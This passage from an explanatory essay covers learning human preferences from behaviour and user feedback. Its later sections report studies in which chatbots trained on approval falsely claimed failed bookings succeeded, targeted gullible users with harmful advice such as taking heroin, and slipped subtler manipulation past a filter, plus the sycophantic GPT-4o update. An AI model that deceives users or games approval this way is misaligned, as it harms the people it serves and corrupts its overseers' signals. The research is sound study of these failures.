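The argument also has an informal step. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes is probably more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Such an account has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even from one occasion to the next. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple method for deriving a sensible account from behaviour.

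None of this quite proves the conjecture. A sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to reproduce someone's behaviour, if her brain really contains something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. The NeurIPS reviewer first called the assumption strong and unjustified, then found the authors' explanation convincing. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, so that part of the result is more secure.

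It is also unclear who needs a learner that starts with no idea of how people make decisions. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function, and that the paper had no experiments with people. Google Maps can suggest good routes by assuming that drivers are noisily rational, and a system that only imitates people doesn't need to separate what they want from their mistakes. Preferring simple explanations is also useful once the planner is fixed. For example, Shehab and colleagues can efficiently find the explanation of a person's behaviour in which her preferences change the fewest times.

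The result matters most for systems meant to do better than the people they learn from, because these systems have to know which actions to copy and which to correct. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the theorem is neither irrelevant nor a proof that nobody can know anything about anyone, and complains that readers tend to take it as one or the other.

### What has to be added

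People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* gives the example of anchoring, the tendency for irrelevant numbers to influence people's estimates and offers. Almost everyone regards it as a bias rather than a reflection of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake or a real want. One example is the principle of charity, the assumption that the people we are interpreting are mostly reasonable.

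The same essay considers the assumption that people are right when they express regret. If the dieter says after every dessert that she wishes she had refused, she can't simply want cake and choose well. A sceptic could still propose a planner that is sensible about food but perverse about speech. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simpler explanations now counts against it. Armstrong adds that observation can't show whether such an assumption is correct, and that it should be judged by whether it gives a good definition of what people want. The assumption about regret would sometimes fail that test, since the nurse's regret at six in the morning may not match her view on calm reflection.

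Another option is to label some examples of biases and let a system generalise from them. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough for the system to grasp the concept, and it can then learn much more about biases from psychology papers and novels. Without the concept, it would treat those texts as just more examples of things people do. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, for example, is formally very similar to a taste, and a system might classify every labelled case correctly and still get new ones wrong. Greater intelligence would not help, because the labels do not determine how new cases should be classified.

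A reader of Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Impatience, for example, affects people's actions more than their stated preferences, so a difference between the two may indicate a bias. Martin expected the comparison to reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that this has run into serious practical difficulties.

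Most researchers fix the planner's form in advance and leave a few parts adjustable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play repeated games. It estimates their preferences together with how precisely they choose, how often they repeat themselves, how often they plan only one step ahead, and how often they lapse altogether. This can work well if the real mistakes are of these kinds.

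Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. She calls either way, but if she were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from his manner. That reader would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" means what it seems to mean, and a brain doesn't have such labels.

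### Anchors and sets

As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal only differences between the values of actions. Values of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea produce the same behaviour as 6 and 5. Economists therefore often use an *anchor*, an action or policy whose reward they already know. If the observer knows that tea is worth 0, coffee must be worth 1. Similarly, an observer who assumes that doing nothing is always worth 0 can rule out the payments for entering and leaving the kitchen, because they would make doing nothing in the kitchen worth −1.

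For companies, inaction is a natural anchor, because a firm usually earns nothing from a market it does not enter (*Deep PQR*, 2020). The anchor can also be an average. For example, a medical researcher might not know the value of any one treatment but might have records of how patients fared under standard care. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several conditions of this kind, including the condition that a given policy's expected reward is zero in every situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that fixing a policy's average reward in each situation is enough to single out one reward function.

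But that proof assumes the person is noisily rational. If the observer knows only that refusing cake is worth 0 to the dieter, taking it could still be worth 1 or −1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges this limit. If people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still returns exactly one reward function, which may not be theirs.

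A more cautious approach is to keep every reward function that fits the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues describe a recent shift towards this, but say researchers have not agreed on how to choose among the candidates. If the planner could be anything, every possible reward function would fit, and the set would be useless. With fewer possible planners, an assistant may not have to choose among the remaining reward functions. Suppose the only explanations left are that the dieter wants to avoid cake and always chooses badly, or that she wants to lose weight and is weak-willed. The assistant should keep cake away from her in both cases.

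### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people make decisions will be at least slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much this can distort the inferred reward function. It measures the distortion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

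On this scale, a wrong value for the rationality parameter β does not affect the ranking, because it only makes the inferred rewards too large or too small by a constant factor.

A slightly wrong assumption about patience can cause large errors. Suppose the observer assumes that a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, but for the person it counts for 0.89. Suppose also that the kitchen reward and penalty are a hundred times larger, so that she gains 900 units for entering and loses 1,000 for leaving on the next step. The observer believes these cancel, and so cannot rule them out. At her real level of patience, they add 10 units per visit, which could outweigh everything she cares about. An assistant that maximised this reward function would send her in and out of the kitchen all day. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the mistake about patience, the error can reach 0.5,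 which they describe as very large.

They prove the same for mistakes about how the world works. If the observer thinks a road is jammed on half of all trips, a reward of 1,000 for a jam and −1,000 for a clear road appear to average zero. If the road is actually jammed on 51% of trips, they add an average of 20 units per trip. The gate in Nottingham, which received a large reward because Google's map was wrong, is a milder, real example.

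Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Someone who picks coffee on 50.1% of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it on 49.9%, but has the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate show that for noisy rationality, and for any other planner in which small changes in rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, an observer whose error about behaviour is arbitrarily small can still infer a badly wrong reward function. Getting a coffee drinker's preference backwards matters little if she hardly cares what she drinks, but it could matter a lot if she cares and chooses erratically.

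These theorems are all about guarantees, so they show what could go wrong, not how often it does. A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to propose a reward of 900 units for entering a kitchen, and an anchor would exclude it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, if the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong planners led to large errors in the inferred rewards but more accurate planners reduced those errors. Skalse and Abate advise checking inferred reward functions carefully before relying on them, and combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence.

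## What do ratings and replies from users add?

A user who replies "I said YES or NO only" tells a chatbot's developers that its answer was wrong and roughly why, which they could not have learned from how long the user spent reading it. Ratings and replies are still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too, but developers get around it by assuming that people mostly mean what they say. Even so, many users never react, and some who do are only being polite.

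### From comparisons to scores

Chatbot developers began with ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the developers train a reward model on many such choices. They usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. When a rater chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the 27% chance the model gave B. When a rater chooses B, training narrows the gap in proportion to the 73% chance the model gave A, so surprising choices change the scores more. After enough comparisons, the model can also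 score answers that nobody has rated.

Like the coffee drinker's choices, comparisons show only differences, so the scores for one request can't be compared with the scores for another. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, on their work at Meta training chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They couldn't rely on low scores to find the requests that their chatbot handled badly, because the scores often reflected style or the length of the conversation.

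Comparisons still let developers learn which of two answers a rater prefers. Ordinary use usually can't show this, because a user normally sees only one answer. A rater can also explicitly reject an answer, whereas a user who dislikes one may just close the window.

But the people who rate replies are often not the users. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, and Nie and colleagues had three of them judge the same pairs of replies. When all three agreed, the reward model matched their choice 71% of the time. It matched the choice of one randomly picked annotator only 60% of the time, barely above the 59% it scored before training on these pairs. The annotators presumably disagreed partly out of carelessness and partly because their tastes differed, and a reward model averages over both.

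### What silence means

Implicit feedback comes from the users themselves and doesn't require interrupting them. Meta's researchers tried to predict several kinds of reaction, including heart emojis, thumbs-down and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used only thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose training examples. Continued conversation is also ambiguous, since a user may leave because she has what she came for or write again because she doesn't.

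Often there is no reaction to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as much. People also copy some kinds of answer far more than others. They paste facts into documents, but they rarely copy small talk, however charming. The researchers therefore separate the user's preference from her decision to react:

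Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if she is disposed to react to it, and Y is 1 if she copies it. Only Y appears in the log. If Y is 0, she may have disliked the answer, not been disposed to react, or both.

Suppose users like 60 of every 100 factual answers and 60 of every 100 chatty ones, and copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 10% of the chatty ones. The log then contains 48 copied factual answers and 6 copied chatty ones. A program that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would estimate that users like factual answers eight times as often as chatty ones. But users also liked 12 of the 52 uncopied factual answers (23%) and 54 of the 94 uncopied chatty ones (57%).

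The method trains one network to estimate how likely users are to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to react. It uses both estimates to calculate the chance that a user liked an answer she didn't copy. In the example, a factual answer that the user didn't copy would count as 0.23 of a success and 0.77 of a failure. The method updates both networks with these fractions and repeats the process.

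Wang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the estimated fractions are correct, but that condition is hard to meet using copying rates alone. A copying rate of 48% fits users who like 60% of answers and copy 80% of those, or who like 80% and copy 60% of those. As with the coffee drinker, the record gives only the product of the two rates, so separating them takes other information. The tests don't show whether the method can separate them for real users, because the researchers took answers that already had explicit ratings and simulated who would react. On one of the three datasets, the method explained 52% of the variation in the hidden ratings, compared with 48% for the best rival method and 15% for a program that counted silence as dislike. The method also assumes that people copy only answers they like, though they sometimes copy a bad answer to show a friend how bad it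 is.

People who do react are not typical either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request, but praise was rare. The requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these requests, they found users praising chatbots for going along with things the chatbots should have refused. A chatbot trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn disproportionately from these users.

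### Learning from the next message

A user's reply usually contains more than approval or disapproval. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed a way to use the whole message without raters or a reward model. A language model can often correct its answer once it has the user's complaint, and their method relies on this.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and she complains. The program now adds her complaint to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't generate a new answer. Instead, it goes through the old one token by token (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) and computes how likely the model would have been to write each token with the complaint in front of it:

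Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token in position i, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. The policy π gives the model's probability for the token. Suppose the comma after YES has a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.03 with it. Then A is log 0.05, or about −3, and training makes the comma much less likely in that position. If the probability of YES rises from 0.7 to 0.9, A is about 0.25, and training reinforces it a little. The model gradually learns to answer as it would if the user's next message were already in its context.

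When the user's next message is irrelevant, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. In one example, a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4, and the values were close to zero throughout. When the user's next message was a request to make the email more formal, the values for "Hey" and "Quick" were large and negative.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on about 14,000 real conversations, which yielded some 50,000 replies to learn from. Other researchers had selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback, so the team also tried a random sample of the same size. The table gives scores for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

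| Test | 8B, before | 8B, selected conversations | 8B, random conversations | 4B, before | 4B, selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
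| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

When trained on selected conversations, the larger model improved on everything, though mostly by a point or two. The smaller one gained a lot on general requests but got worse at maths and coding. The larger model also got worse at maths and coding when it was trained on random conversations. The gains don't come from copying the logged answers, which older chatbots had written. When the researchers trained the 4B model only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

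Kleine Buening and colleagues also ask when their method would maximise the user's hidden reward. They make two assumptions, which they describe as idealised. One is that the user chooses her next message by noisy rationality. The other is that the model treats her message as evidence about the answer and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. It follows that, averaged over the messages she might send,

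log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is her reward from the answer y, and Z(x, y) is the term that makes the probabilities of her possible messages add up to one. On this view, reinforcing whatever has a high value on the left also favours answers with a high reward.

The result is weaker than it looks, because Z also depends on the answer. If one answer is worth 5 to her and another is worth 0, whatever she says next, then log Z is also 5 for the first and 0 for the second, and the right-hand side is zero for both. Taken literally, the second assumption also predicts the wrong change in the original example. Her complaint is far more likely after "YES, water is wet" than after "YES", so Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the longer answer. In practice the model lowers it, because it is prompted to use her message as guidance. The evidence for the method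 therefore comes from the test results.

### Whose correction is it?

A user who asks for a more formal email may want formality only with one particular client, but training on the request could make the model more formal with everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each message into separate points. In one message, a user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request an unrelated poem. Every good answer to the original question needs the correction, so the model should learn it as a default. The analogy is optional, and a second component learns when such additions are appropriate. The model learns nothing about the original answer from the request for a poem.

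In a sample of real conversations, one of the researchers' models classified only 19% of the points drawn from users' replies as things any good answer would need. It classified 43% as optional and 38% as giving no reliable direction for improvement. These are a model's classifications, but they suggest that much of what users say in reply is a poor basis for changing how a chatbot responds to everyone.

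Li and colleagues also retested the ETH method, this time with feedback from simulated users. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for one model and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for another. Their own method reached 55.9 and 53.2 for the same two models.

### Repairs that AI judges miss

Some researchers doubt that feedback improves answers. Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two replacements, one from scratch and one using the complaint. A reward model scored the version that used the complaint higher in only 19% of cases. This figure depended heavily on whether the reward model was also given the complaint, and rose to 48% when it was.

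Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring was at fault. They damaged good answers themselves so that they would know what was wrong with each one. One example is a database command that deletes inactive accounts. Without the condition about inactivity, the command still looks reasonable but deletes every account. They made 2,000 such answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. They also collected 1,000 cases of real feedback, leaving out complaints that reflected only one user's taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

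Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, repaired 86% of the damaged answers without feedback and 96% with it. Feedback raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 43% to 78% in one of the paper's tallies and from 49% to 81% in another. In a smaller test, even just telling Qwen that something was wrong raised its rate to 60%. With real feedback, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

The figures for real feedback are less trustworthy. An AI judge decided whether each new answer had dealt with the user's complaint, which favours the version whose writer had read the complaint. The researchers compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

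Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two new answers was better, without telling it about the feedback. For the larger model's answers to the damaged set, it preferred the version written without feedback 38% of the time and the version written with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. That could be reasonable where both versions had fixed the fault. But even where only the version with feedback had fixed it, the judge picked that version just 55% of the time on the damaged set and 34% on real conversations. For the smaller model's answers, the figures were 81% and 54%.

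When the judge compared an original answer with its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Comparing two independent rewrites is harder, because they differ in dozens of ways and a missing condition is easy to overlook among changes of tone and layout. The researchers found that rewrites without feedback contained relatively more changes of style, and they think the judge gave these too much weight. Models also tended to overlook faults they could not fix without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it was right 88% of the time on faults it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on faults it could fix only with feedback.

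This makes Liu and colleagues' 19% weak evidence against feedback. It also makes the ETH results harder to interpret, since AI judges scored three of the five tests in the table. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback, so their study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain without the user's message.

### Thanks for trying

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) examined what happens when a system keeps learning from reactions for weeks. Each day a small language model shopped in a simulated online store, and each night a program retrained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 115 such experiments, some lasting a simulated year, all with simulated customers.

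When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 in a week and fell to 27 by the end of the second. Kongsilp also built a judge that read only the customer's request and reaction. An early version scored polite farewells as approval. It gave the top score when a customer wrote "thank you so much for trying" after the model had failed to buy them shoes. Three of the five runs with that judge collapsed on the first day, after the model had learned from one to three such failures.

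A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether learning from so few caused the decline. Shopping was also a narrow test, since almost all the model learned was to complete a purchase.

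Reading customers' reactions more accurately can't help when the customers don't know what happened. In a second test, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see. Customers often sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. The judge understood their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger of two models trained this way went from completing 23% of tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so learning from wrongly accepted attempts may explain only part of the drop. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could also be chance.

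Kongsilp proposes that these systems learn from what customers do later, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or asking for the same thing again. This can catch failures that polite replies hide, as when a customer gives up without buying anything, or thanks the system for a wrong order and returns it a week later.

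## What happens when a system is rewarded for pleasing its users?

A customer who thanks a chatbot for a booking it never made is reacting sincerely to a false report. A reward model trained on many such reactions would correctly predict her thanks. This becomes a problem when developers use the model to train the chatbot, because the chatbot can earn her thanks either by booking a table or by falsely claiming to have booked one.

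Suppose 90% of customers approve when a chatbot tells them their table is booked, and 20% approve when it tells them the booking system is down. While the chatbot reports honestly, approval is a fairly good sign that a customer has a table. If developers train the chatbot to raise approval, it can lie when the system is down and raise approval from 20% to 90%. The reward model still predicts customers' reactions as accurately as before, but approval no longer shows who has a table.

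Systems also exploit errors in the reward model, which is a different problem. When Meta tested the twelfth version of its character chatbot on users' conversations, a reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. Yet Nie and colleagues found that the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. A test on real users exposed this problem because they liked the new version less than the reward model predicted, but it would not expose the lying chatbot, whose customers really do approve.

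### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with a language model that played the user and rated each conversation on a ten-point scale. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

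The experiments used four settings. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist and rewarded it for supporting their worst impulses. After training, it told a chef who had survived an overdose that taking a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. In another setting, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with whatever they seemed to believe, even praising Stalin.

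In the third setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping a drug that protects a transplanted organ. A second model predicted whether they would do it. Users who did had a good experience in the simulation and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

The fourth setting was a booking service whose booking tool always failed and returned an error message that users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had not tried to book, or talk users out of booking.

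Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some conversations about harmful decisions. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the researchers let the trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it occasionally wrote about exploiting the user, but far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for them. In one test, the chatbot read that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but it still recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

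### Two users in a hundred

Few people want a therapist to recommend heroin, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. They gave the chatbot notes describing each user as gullible or independent. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to identify them even when they made up 2% of users. It advised an independent man who had shouted at his wife and staff to look for the causes of his anger, but told a gullible man with the same problem that his wife should be more submissive and his staff more afraid.

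When only 2% of users were gullible, they fared about as badly as when they were more common. An online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception* suggests that the number of such users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if much less than 5% of its training data is about the city. If so, a very small minority of a product's hundred million users could supply plenty of examples. In further tests, where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot could also learn to identify them from subtle differences in their first messages, or from their second message when the first did not distinguish them.

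Standard tests missed most of this. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people who need correcting, the original model scored 0.14 and the model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13. The benchmark questions did not include notes describing a gullible user.

One of the two countermeasures Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up most of the data. But it lowered the score on the sycophancy benchmark to 0.06, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

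Having a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. It apparently learned from the conversations that passed the filter that slightly more encouragement got slightly higher ratings, and it became increasingly encouraging. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost all of its therapy conversations.

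In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but didn't catch subtler manipulation. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot trained with the filter agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This manipulation is harder to detect than a false booking, which the user discovers on arriving at the festival.

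### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show what training can do if some users reward bad answers. The researchers chose the proportion of such users and wrote the prompts, so the experiments don't measure how common these users are in reality. The 2% figure is an assumption, but it is much more plausible than assuming that every user wants encouragement to take heroin. The booking result depends less on users' personalities, since even a sensible customer can't see a hidden error message.

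The settings also gave the chatbot few honest ways to please users. The booking tool never worked, so the chatbot could not earn approval by making a booking. In a real service, most bookings succeed, and some customers who receive false confirmations come back to complain. The amount of lying in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much a deployed system would lie.

Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues with human raters, models trained on ratings learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

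### The GPT-4o update

A few months after the first of these experiments, OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

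OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

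Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI released the update because its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy and a trial with a small number of users went well. The company's measures in such trials included thumbs-up ratings, so it was checking the model partly with the kind of signal it had just trained the model to produce. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a model when testers have serious doubts about its behaviour, even if the figures look good.

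*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) sets a similar limit on a system that predicts whether users will return to a chatbot within six hours. The developers use its predictions to choose which new versions to test on users, but never to approve a launch or measure welfare.

OpenAI's account supports the view that ratings contributed to the flattery, but it can't show how much. It is an early assessment by the company responsible, and the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to act within days. It might not have acted so quickly if the model had flattered only a few susceptible people.

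### Measurements from 2026

Researchers have since looked for the same pressure in much larger collections of real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

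The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then complained that "it wasn't me". Users seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm only once they have noticed it. We can't tell from the study whether the risky answers caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

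A reward model need not inherit this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It chose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over people's judgement. In this respect, its choices were about as good as answers picked at random.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, since a chatbot ought to agree with people who are right. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers to their own requests, the more agreeable answer won 28% of votes and the less agreeable one won 20%. This gap of about 9 points grew to 23 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In a dataset of judgements by annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often for such claims. The datasets differ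 in many ways, but people may well be easier to flatter when they are judging answers addressed to them.

Personal information about the user also increases flattery, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points.

Most sycophancy probably begins before a model is trained on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from comparisons between answers. That stage increased it in only four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 points. On one test, Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 45% of the time after that stage, down from 51%. But these models learned from fixed collections of comparisons, which give a model much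 less opportunity to learn what pleases its own users than repeated rounds of thumbs-up ratings do.

A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among its highest-scoring ones. If 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic, training will increase sycophancy if 50% of its best-rated answers are sycophantic, and reduce it if only 20% are. Meta's thumbs-up data leaned towards flattery because, as Nie and colleagues found, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the user and the chatbot are exchanging compliments and saying good night. Users also often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-up would learn to ask fewer.

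### When the system changes what people want

In most of these cases, a user who learned all the facts would withdraw her approval. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when the system changes what she wants and she is glad of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her to eat well. She then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

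Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind, and let the system's actions move the person between these states. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, so each later one is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him three conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system judged by Bob's reaction at each moment will therefore convert him.

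They compare eight answers to the question of which wants should count.

| Judge the system by | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants at each moment | She is the one living through it | It pays to make her easier to please |
| What she wants at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| What she wanted at the start | The system gains nothing by winning her over | It holds her to views she may have outgrown |
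| What she would have come to want without the system | She can still change in her own way | The system can't help her to want better things |
| What she wants at each moment, but with no influence on how her wants develop | It rules out manipulation | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only her next reaction | The system can't plan to change her | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
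| One privileged set of wants, such as those she would have on reflection | Some wants are better founded than others | Somebody has to choose them |
| All the wants she could come to have, acting only if none of them makes this worse than doing nothing | No version of her loses | Her possible selves may agree on very little |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over long periods come closest to the first answer. Standard chatbot training resembles the second, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Some of the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies thanked it for opening their eyes, so those conversations were successes by the second standard.

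Judging a system by a user's original wants can also lead it to change them, although this standard seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant will keep encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

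Looking only at the next reaction also fails because it leads a system to choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid this, but a longer period also gives a system time to gain reward by changing people, as it does with Bob.

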